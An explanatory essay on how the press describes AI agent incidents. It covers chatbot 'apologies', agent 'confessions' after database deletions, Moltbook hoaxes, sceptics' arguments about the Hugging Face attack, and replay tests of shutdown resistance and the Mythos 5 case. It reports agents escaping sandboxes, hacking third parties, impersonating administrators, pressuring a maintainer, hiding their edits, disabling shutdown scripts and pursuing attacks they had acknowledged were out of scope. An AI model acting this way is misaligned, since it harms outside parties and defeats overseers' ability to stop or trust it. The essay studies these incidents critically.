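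Active sentences like these are especially common in incident reports. Such agentive wording makes the AI the doer in the sentence, as in "the agent deleted the files", but doesn't necessarily imply a mental state. None of these studies looked at incident coverage separately, and a search for mental verbs would miss many of the words typical of that coverage, such as "escaped", "went rogue" and "confessed".

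They also measured style rather than accuracy. An anthropomorphic sentence can be true. Shardlow and colleagues class the statement that a model "writes" something as explicitly anthropomorphic, but it is usually true in the plain sense. Finding over-attribution requires comparing a sentence with the evidence for it, which a word count can't do. Mackiewicz similarly told Draisey that strict lists of permitted and forbidden words are a mistake, and that writers should think about how their particular readers will understand their wording.

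Specialists also find it hard to avoid humanising AI. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who has written about AI for decades, told Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, that she still has to search her drafts for every "AI" to check how she has used it.

### Apologies and confessions

A reporter who quotes an AI's apology doesn't need to add any humanising words, because the apology already contains them. The best-known example involves a chatbot rather than an agent, but reporters have made the same mistake with both.

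Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts public replies on the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, users were getting it to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Its reporters also found a post from Grok that began "Dear Community" and expressed deep regret for one such image. The post gave "a failure in safeguards" as the cause and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

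Reuters put this into its story under a headline beginning "Grok says", and other newsrooms adapted it. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collects the resulting coverage. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. That phrase came from a different Grok post, which according to Futurism was a reply to a user who had been complaining for days. Ball points out that the Guardian attributed the promise of improvements to xAI itself.

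xAI had promised nothing of the kind. A user had asked Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and Grok had written one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) describes what happened when another user asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and advised people who couldn't handle innovation to log off. Other users had it redo the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character.

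The case against the headlines doesn't depend on Techdirt's argument that no language model can apologise because it has no sense of what is happening. Even if Grok could feel remorse, it wrote regret for one user and defiance for another, so neither text is much evidence of its state, and neither could commit the company to anything. X published its first official response on 3 January. It blamed users and didn't apologise for what Grok did, as reported in Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 6 January, Wired reporters still counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes of Grok's public output.

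Reuters amended its headline and its story, but most of the other misleading headlines were still online as of 7 January, according to Techdirt. Ars Technica knew that the apology came from a user's request, but its first report on the affair, *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), still said that Grok had "admitted" generating the images, and explained the request only in the next sentence.

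Molloy objects mainly that such headlines let a company avoid questions, since readers assume that somebody has taken responsibility. The same wording can also hide a real apology. In July 2025 NBC News reported that Grok had apologized for antisemitic posts. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an earlier essay in the same newsletter as Molloy's, notes that xAI had written that statement. A reader comparing the two headlines could not tell that the company was behind one apology and a random user was behind the other.

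That essay was mainly about the *Wall Street Journal*. In July 2025 the newspaper told subscribers in an alert that ChatGPT, "in a stunning moment of self reflection", had admitted to fuelling a man's delusions. The man had become convinced in conversations with ChatGPT that he had found a way to travel faster than light, and doctors later treated him in hospital for manic episodes. His mother then typed "please self-report what went wrong" into the chat. Because she asked what went wrong, rather than whether anything had, almost any cooperative answer would have read as an admission.

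The newspaper didn't need one, because it had the conversation itself, in which ChatGPT had reassured the man when he showed signs of distress. It had also established that OpenAI knew by April, a month before the harmful exchanges, that the model was too flattering. This is much better evidence of what went wrong, and it concerns people who can be held responsible. The alert left this evidence out, and a newspaper can do little to correct an alert once subscribers have read it on their phones.

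An investigator can often check a coding agent's confession, and parts of it turn out to be wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, "admitted" to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries".

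The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back. He tried anyway and recovered it. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that, according to Replit's own guide, a rollback covered changes to the database. The agent was wrong about a simple matter it could have looked up, so there is much less reason to believe its claim that it panicked, which nobody can check. Lemkin had also been pressuring the agent. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had it write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team.

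The PocketOS case of April 2026 shows how much a confession can leave out. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that an agent had deleted the firm's entire database in nine seconds and then confessed. The confession, which Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* printed at length, is about the agent's own failings. The agent had guessed, without checking or reading the documentation, that the deletion would affect only a test copy. The swearing that made the confession seem emotional was apparently quoted from the agent's instructions, which included a rule, in capitals, never to guess.

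Railway, the company that hosted the database, explained the incident differently in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The access token the agent found was valid for everything in the customer's account, because the process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. Deletions through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours and could be undone, but the agent used a route that deleted data immediately. That route also made the backups appear to be gone, but Railway had kept copies elsewhere and restored the data within days.

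Railway had its own reputation to protect, and it blamed "your AI" in the title of its post. But it also admitted several faults of its own, none of which were in the agent's confession. The agent could hardly have known about Railway's offsite copies. A reader who took the confession as the full explanation would have concluded that the agent needed better principles, and would have missed the unsafe delete command that Railway later fixed.

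Live Science updated its story the same day with Railway's statement that it had restored the data, but kept "then confesses" in the headline. Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in a separate article, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Researchers have several reasons to distrust these explanations. Developers train language models to produce fluent and helpful text, and a fluent explanation may not give the real reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that models can also contradict themselves when someone rephrases the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess a writer's age, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. A model that takes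 the blame so reliably will probably do so after an incident too, whether or not a badly designed token was the larger cause.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. But a person who confesses usually has memories that nobody else has, and usually has something to lose. An agent explaining itself in the same session can describe its commands correctly because it has the record of them, but an investigator can read the same record. What the agent wrote before the deletion is better evidence of its reasons than what it wrote after an angry question.

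There is some evidence that models can report on themselves, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it mixed. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than another model with the same information about it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) lists further studies in which models could sometimes describe rules they had picked up in training without being told them. These results concern lasting habits, and some of them needed special training, so they give little support to an agent's account of why it ran a particular command. Investigators can still use a confession as a list of things to check. For example, they can easily compare the PocketOS agent's admission that it hadn't been asked to delete anything with the log.

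News outlets still publish stories in which an agent apologizes or confesses. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, "then apologized for doing so". In November, a University of Chicago law professor asked an agent to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his lecture notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* includes the words "humbled agent admits". The quotation that follows starts with "You're right to be angry", which suggests that the agent sounded humble in response to the professor's tone.

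### When a person is behind the story

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy missile sites. A human operator could forbid a strike. Hamilton said the drone scored points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator who kept stopping it. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

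The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary, and a week later the story was widely reported. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The society added his correction to its summary, and Vice rewrote its headline.

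As a thought experiment, the story is a fair illustration of reward hacking, and Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. But the reports were frightening because they presented it as something that had happened. For about a day, hardly anyone asked to see the drone or a log, neither of which existed. Journalists had some excuse, because the story had come from an officer whose job was testing AI.

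Moltbook was harder to judge, because much of it was real. The site opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post and humans could watch. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion, debating whether they were conscious and proposing to talk somewhere that humans couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared one of the proposals to talk privately and called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. In the AI field, "takeoff" means a sudden, self-sustaining rise in what AI can do.

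Then researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners. The site could not check whether an AI or a person had written a post, and until it secured the database, outsiders could have changed existing posts. On 6 February *MIT Technology Review* reported that the post Karpathy had shared came from a human posing as a bot. By then Karpathy had called the site a "dumpster fire", though he still thought that so many connected agents were worth taking seriously.

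In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, used the timing of agents' posts to look for human involvement. Most of the agents ran on software that wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself posts in a steady rhythm, and a person giving it instructions disturbs that rhythm. Li traced six of the site's viral episodes and found none that had clearly started with an agent acting alone. The method can't show how much the person contributed. An owner might have dictated a manifesto word for word or just told the agent to write something interesting. It was also unclear how much a person had contributed when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer that February.

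Agents wrote a great many of Moltbook's posts, and the security hole put real people's data at risk. But the posts that spread furthest were those that sounded most like a plot, which people had the most reason to fake. Five months later, agents at OpenAI set up an unauthorised message board, and this time no human was writing the posts. Anyone who had concluded from Moltbook that such stories are always hoaxes would have been wrong about this one.

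## How coverage comes to explain incidents away

People who doubt these stories can be wrong too, even when they have good reasons. Before Ajeya Cotra helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, she had seen reports that OpenAI's agents were "leaving notes" for each other, and she assumed that somebody had garbled the facts. Agents routinely leave notes for their later selves, because when a long task fills an agent's working memory, its software often has it write a summary and continue from that. The reports could have been describing those notes, or agents occasionally coming across one another's files. When Cotra saw the data, she learned that the agents had sent tens of thousands of messages on one board and had set up several others. She later listed this among the things she had been very wrong about.

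Other people had dismissed the same kind of report without any such theory. In July Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, posted on Bluesky about a Reuters story in which an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. As he recounts in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, some replies called the story a sales pitch, some said that software has no intent, and some said that the model had merely learned from hacker stories. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, hadn't seen the logs either, and METR's report doesn't confirm the particular notes that Reuters described. But Cotra's guess could be tested, and the files proved it wrong, while no file could have changed the mind of someone who objected that software has no intent.

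People who play an incident down usually rely on one of five arguments. Each has some truth to it, and some of the people who make them know the evidence well.

### "It is only code"

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected that Patel's essay on the agents' "civilizations" treated software as if it were somebody. Axios quoted his comment that an agent follows its code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The strongest version of the argument is that every step an agent takes is calculated from the model's parameters and the text it has been working on, so there is nothing left for a wish or a grudge to explain. People who attribute wishes or grudges to an agent anyway may come to believe that it has experiences. Gizmodo reports that Seth also worries they will then want to give it legal rights.

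The argument that an agent only follows its code is a good answer to claims about feelings. Grok wrote regret for one user and defiance for another because each had asked for it, which can be explained without emotion. But "code" is a misleading word for the source of an agent's behaviour. Engineers at OpenAI wrote the software that ran the agents, but they did not write instructions to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to predict what an agent will do. The argument also applies equally to an agent that breaks into a company and one that refuses, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

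An episode in METR's report shows the difficulty. One agent found email credentials in a rented sandbox that the agents had taken over. It considered emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset, wondered whether this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and asked the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea for that reason, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected seems to have originally found and shared the Hugging Face credentials. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so the same "code" probably produced both the proposal and the objection.

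Comparing the agents to water also leaves out that they often accepted a disadvantage in order to learn something. Some left scripts that would message the board when the scorer opened a certain file, although they knew their own runs would be over by then and they would never see the result.

Two other sceptics compared the agents to dogs, which is a better comparison because a dog has goals. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley imagines a dog that has to fetch a ball and, with the garden gate open, finds the easiest one in the park down the road. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, imagines strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope that it will clear the backyard. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged some cars, Newport argues, people would blame whoever had attached the weedwhacker rather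 than say that the dog had gone rogue.

Newport, a computer scientist, bases his argument on how agents work. A control program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The model generates plausible text, but the step it describes may not be acceptable. He argues that a junior engineer who had to break into a test server wouldn't steal the answers instead, because the engineer would understand what the test was for. METR's evidence partly contradicts the implication that agents lack this understanding, since they often wrote that an action was outside the task and then did it. Newport could reply that those sentences were just more plausible text. Neither reading undermines his main conclusion that these systems don't reliably keep to human norms. His comparison with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has never caused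 this kind of trouble, is weaker because AlphaFold has no tools to cause it with.

### "It did what it was told"

In early August, Seth told the BBC that the agents in Anthropic's incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *'Going rogue'*, quotes this with approval. Seth's claim was a fair reading of Anthropic's first explanation, much of which the company did not withdraw until September. But "exactly" was too strong even then, because nobody had told a model to publish a malicious package where strangers would install it.

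The journalist Eoin Higgins makes the more cautious claim that nobody had told OpenAI's agents not to hack. He was writing in September about incidents in which the agents had got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments. According to a *New York Times* report he quotes, the agents had to collect mundane data and turned to hacking techniques when they struggled to get it from websites. Higgins sees no sign that OpenAI had restricted them from doing this, and concludes that "rogue" is the wrong word for behaviour that was merely unexpected.

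Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that the AI was, in some sense, only doing what it was told, since OpenAI's prompt presumably didn't forbid hacking other companies for the answers. But it considers this a poor reason to deny that a misaligned AI had gone rogue. Instructions always leave out most of what the person giving them takes for granted, so an employee who breaks into a filing cabinet to look up a figure can't defend this by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

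In October, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) applied the argument to the July attack. Higgins wrote that the agents "were not properly restricted", that they had coordinated as instructed, and that they had followed directives to leave a trail of documentation. METR's report contradicts most of this. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI hadn't provided the message board, and one agent reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that the board was risky because the task didn't tell agents to help each other.

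The agents also recognised that the attack was out of bounds. METR's investigators used a model to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. The model found that agents often said so, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The samples were small and the model did most of the reading, but other evidence supports the finding. One agent sent malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which is hard to explain if it thought it had permission.

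Part of Higgins's argument is still sound. METR notes that agents received assignments from other agents on the board and may have taken these for instructions, and an OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases. Higgins is also right that METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so we can't learn from its report how well the company had restricted the agents, only that they knew about the restrictions they broke.

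Knowing that an agent isn't pursuing an agenda of its own is no reason to stop worrying, because even perfect obedience to a goal wouldn't make it safe. Buckley told Live Science that the models hadn't developed their own agenda or attacked Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache". In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom agrees with Buckley about the facts but finds the framing deeply misleading. *Going rogue* compares the agents to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is given the goal of making paperclips and destroys the world by pursuing it without limit. By Buckley's standard, that machine wouldn't have gone rogue either.

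### "The fault is human"

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, wants people to look at the laboratories instead of the agents. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that researchers at AI companies are "locked into a race", and that anything that gets in the way of better models, including security, works against their strongest incentive. He also blames training. "There's no evil intent," he wrote in another post, which Axios reported. In his account, the agents were solving the kind of problem that people had repeatedly trained them to score well on.

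Security specialists mostly agree with him about the laboratories. In October the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen of them for an article arguing that AI companies were skipping security basics. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quoted experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test seemed "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thought the company should have cut the test off from the outside world, although he admitted he didn't know the details of the set-up.

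This argument has the most evidence. In its own report, OpenAI describes warnings that staff noticed in May and didn't pass on, and acknowledges that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the most careful case. He told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and the UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

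But in each incident, agents with a route to outside systems did things there that nobody had authorised. Better monitoring might have stopped them sooner, but it wouldn't explain why they kept doing it. Catalini's point about training helps explain that, and it makes the agents' behaviour matter more, because if training taught a model to get a high score by any available route, the model will bring that habit to its next task, where the security may be no better.

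Some critics write as if crediting an agent with any intention reduced the company's share of the blame. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio objects to people who build and deploy these systems and then blame "a system from nowhere". Goedecke finds the essay puzzling. He points out that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that the interns had no minds before blaming OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worries about the models and also holds the company responsible. He asked on CBS what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one, and he told Scientific American that the responsibility was OpenAI's. "You're building the AI," he said. "You have to be able to contain it."

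The argument also suits the companies more than its supporters tend to notice. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. A company can fix a misconfigured network quickly and say so, but it is much harder to announce that its product understood a limit and ignored it. The operational explanation may still be true, but a reader who accepts it because it sounds tough on the company should know that the company offered it first.

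### When a person takes the blame

The term "human error" also doesn't specify who made the error. Critics of OpenAI usually mean its executives, but in other incidents people have blamed whoever was working most directly with the machine.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A control room light had misled them by going out when the system signaled a valve to close, even though the valve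 had stuck open.

Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times over its coding agent Kiro is similar in some ways. In February 2026 the newspaper reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour disruption the previous December. Its sources inside Amazon said engineers had let the agent deal with a problem, and it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. In a published rebuttal, Amazon called the event "user error, not AI error", because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and stressed that only one service in one region had gone down.

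Amazon was right about the scale, and right that Kiro couldn't have deleted anything without those permissions. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. Any developer tool might do the same damage with the wrong settings, as the company argued, but few would suggest deleting a live environment as a repair. The "user" was Amazon's own engineer, using a product that Amazon sells to other companies. Afterwards Amazon began requiring a second person to review this kind of access, which suggests it found more to fix than one employee's mistake.

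Elish's idea fits only in part, because the engineers chose to let Kiro work without supervision. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the result was foreseeable. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls the wider problem "accountability laundering". In a talk that Ahmed quotes, she compares it to a shell game in which the designer, the company deploying the system, its client and the end user can all say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

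After an agent deleted Summer Yue's inbox, someone asked her online whether she had been testing its limits on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she answered, explaining that weeks of success on a dummy inbox had made her overconfident. She was partly right, because she had given the agent the power to delete real mail. But inexperience is a poor explanation for a mistake by someone who works on AI alignment for a living. Once the agent had lost her instruction to ask first, she tried to stop it from her phone, failed, and had to run to her computer. More careful wording probably would not have prevented this, even from an expert. The agent needed a limit that still applied after the instruction was lost, and a stop button that worked.

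### "It is marketing"

Some people who call these incidents marketing believe that companies stage or invent them, while others believe only that companies profit from real ones. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

According to Haggstrom, a Swedish robotics professor suggested in a newspaper interview that the Hugging Face attack might have been a publicity stunt. When Haggstrom criticised this in print, an academic computer scientist was among those who wrote to defend the idea. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a September *New York Post* investigation in which industry insiders accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of overselling their incidents to win rules against competitors. Hussain adds that the order of events suggests a carefully sequenced publicity campaign, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic made their announcements within about two weeks.

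The order of the disclosures has a simpler explanation than staging. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's later disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. To stage this, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's cooperation and about 1,300 long transcripts that could deceive METR's investigators. It would have done all this to publicize its own failure to notice for days that its agents had broken into another company.

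The claim that companies profit from real incidents is much stronger. At the Black Hat conference, an OpenAI engineering leader called the attack a "watershed moment for computer security", an odd way for a company to describe its own failure. Buckley, whom Haggstrom criticises, was careful about this. He told Live Science that such announcements come from an industry competing to build powerful models, but that this "doesn't make the findings untrue", and that readers should separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

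The technology journalist Bode puts less effort into separating them in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*. He lists five reasons why executives like stories about rogue AI, including that the stories make the software look more capable than it is and scare lawmakers into writing rules that keep competitors out. These motives are plausible, but a writer who is sure of them can easily get careless about what happened. Bode writes that OpenAI's models took "an open door" out of their sandbox, when they had found and exploited a flaw that nobody knew about.

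The investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to write rules in its favour. He thought Patel's essay would help start "Phase 2 of 'shut down open source'", meaning restrictions on AI models that anyone can download and run. He may be right, even if every word of the essay is accurate. But the incident had already given supporters of open models an argument. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese open models because the safeguards on leading American models got in the way. Within days, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, and OpenAI had signed a letter defending open models. OpenAI had reportedly also lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, so its position is unclear.

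People who call the danger exaggerated can have interests too. Hussain quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissing "doomsday narratives". Nvidia sells AI companies the chips they train their models on, and would lose a great deal from a slowdown. Checking what happened is more useful than comparing motives, and sometimes it turns up marketing. When screenshots of agents on Moltbook planning to talk in private went viral in January, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into three of them. He linked two to people who were promoting AI messaging apps and couldn't find the third post. His institute warns that AI could wipe out humanity, so he had no general wish to play the story down.

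### "It was only a test"

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack. They had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions and told the models to break into things. Car makers crash cars on purpose, and nobody concludes from the wreckage that the car is dangerous to drive. The Axios article on open doors makes a similar point, that the models attacked real systems while trying to complete their tests "rather than going completely rogue".

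This argument is largely right about fully staged tests. Nobody received the blackmail message from Claude Opus 4, because its target was fictional. The argument is also a good reason not to apply the figures from a hacking test to the public products. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

But Hugging Face wasn't taking part in a test. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science she was most concerned that the victim was a third party and not the company running the experiment.

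The UK AI Security Institute's incident is harder to explain away, because its agents didn't have to escape from anything. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them. When somebody publicly challenged its submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

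About 92 per cent of the runs involved no such action, so the challenge alone can't explain what happened. Some of the variation between runs may come from differences between the models, which the total doesn't show. The institute wrote that it had never seen autonomy and deception this clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

The agents that got into government databases weren't in a hacking test. OpenAI described most of the activity it had reviewed as routine research, such as finding public information to answer questions. So "they were testing its hacking skills" doesn't explain why an agent would hack a website when it only had to look something up. The activity did take place during training and evaluation, so it doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

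### Sceptics who take the danger seriously

A writer can reject the word "rogue" and still take an incident seriously. Techdirt, which calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, describes three incidents in detail and reports that increasingly worried researchers are calling for a slowdown. In one incident, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They imitated one of its administrators by registering the same name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Techdirt calls this worrying without claiming that the agents had any feelings about the administrator.

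Buckley doesn't think the Hugging Face attack showed malice, but he considers it significant that the models linked several flaws across different systems and kept up a complex series of actions. Newport denies that agents are devious but still thinks it "spectacularly negligent" to give them hacking tools and leave them alone for days. Even Bode, who is contemptuous of the coverage, calls the attack an important milestone and worries about what people could do with such tools.

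A sceptic who has looked at the evidence can usually name something that would change their mind. Newport would have to reconsider if the agents had been closely supervised, and Martin would have to if the attacks had succeeded even though somebody was watching. The replies that Newton collected on Bluesky, however, would fit any incident, including one that shut down a hospital.

Sceptics can also point to facts that alarmed writers leave out. Bode quotes a BBC report on an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that the agents attacking Hugging Face took inefficient routes, repeated steps they had already completed and produced large numbers of incoherent commands. This is useful evidence against describing the agents as masterminds, but it is less reassuring for other companies, because the agents still got in.

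## How investigators test what an agent was doing

When an agent breaks into a stranger's system, some readers conclude that it meant to and others that it malfunctioned. The log of a single run often fits both explanations. Investigators can learn more from a replay test, in which they run the scenario again with one circumstance changed.

Investigators start by turning each possible explanation into a prediction. Suppose an agent attacks a programmer after writing that the programmer is a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, the agent should attack less often once someone tells it that the programmer is real. If the agent will do almost anything to finish its task, that information should make little difference, but permission to give up should make attacks less common. An agent that wanted to do damage for its own sake would have no reason to accept that permission. If the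 attack was a random glitch, it should occur about equally often whatever the investigators change.

The investigators then run the original and the changed version many times and compare how often the attack happens. A model's output is partly random, so the same starting point can lead to an attack in one run and a refusal in the next. The comparison is evidence about the agent's aim, but not about whether the agent felt anything.

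### The shutdown dispute

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs, but adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced that to 7 of 100. The result became widely known as an AI refusing to be switched off, and the obvious explanation seemed to be a drive to survive.

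Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that unclear instructions were causing the resistance. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but didn't specify which mattered more. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reran the test with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown even if it left problems unsolved. The resistance disappeared in every model they tested, including o3. A model determined to survive should still have resisted at least some of the time, so the result was strong evidence against self-preservation as the explanation, at least in this set-up.

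That September, Palisade published a larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models still disabled the mechanism when explicitly told not to interfere, in some cases up to 97 per cent of the time. How often they did so depended both on how clearly the prompt stated the instruction and on how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. The second effect is harder to explain as confusion about priorities. It might come from something like a preference for continuing to run, or from the many stories in the training data in which a threatened machine fights back. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, people who need to stop an agent in a hurry may not word the order as carefully as the DeepMind researchers did.

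*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes a broader criticism of such research. It compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky was forming sentences, but when he reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits and had no clear theory to test. They warn that researchers studying scheming risk the same mistakes.

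The warning was reasonable, and it also applies to many of the headlines about agents. But researchers can rerun a language model from the same moment with something changed, whereas Terrace couldn't go back and give Nim a different teacher. Summerfield was also a research director at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had to explain an incident of its own a year later.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

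On 28 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The transfers led investigators to the hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The institute counted ten such runs in total, so if both counts used the same criteria, only one involved another model.

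Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The mildest explanation is that it believed they were. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains how the institute tested this, and the full results are in the technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

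The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had been working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue from the edited summary, while another program simulated responses from websites and tools so that nothing reached the outside world. In others they asked the model questions about the maintainer.

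Once the summary included about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5, when questioned, answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it continued to prepare or attempt the attack just as often as before, including in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake about who the maintainer was.

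When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The behaviour would otherwise fit a random glitch, but a glitch wouldn't respond to an instruction. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but it is clearly far below the rate without the ban. Three attacks despite an explicit ban are still worrying, although the ban appeared in the model's notes on its own earlier work, and operators would normally put such a limit in their instructions.

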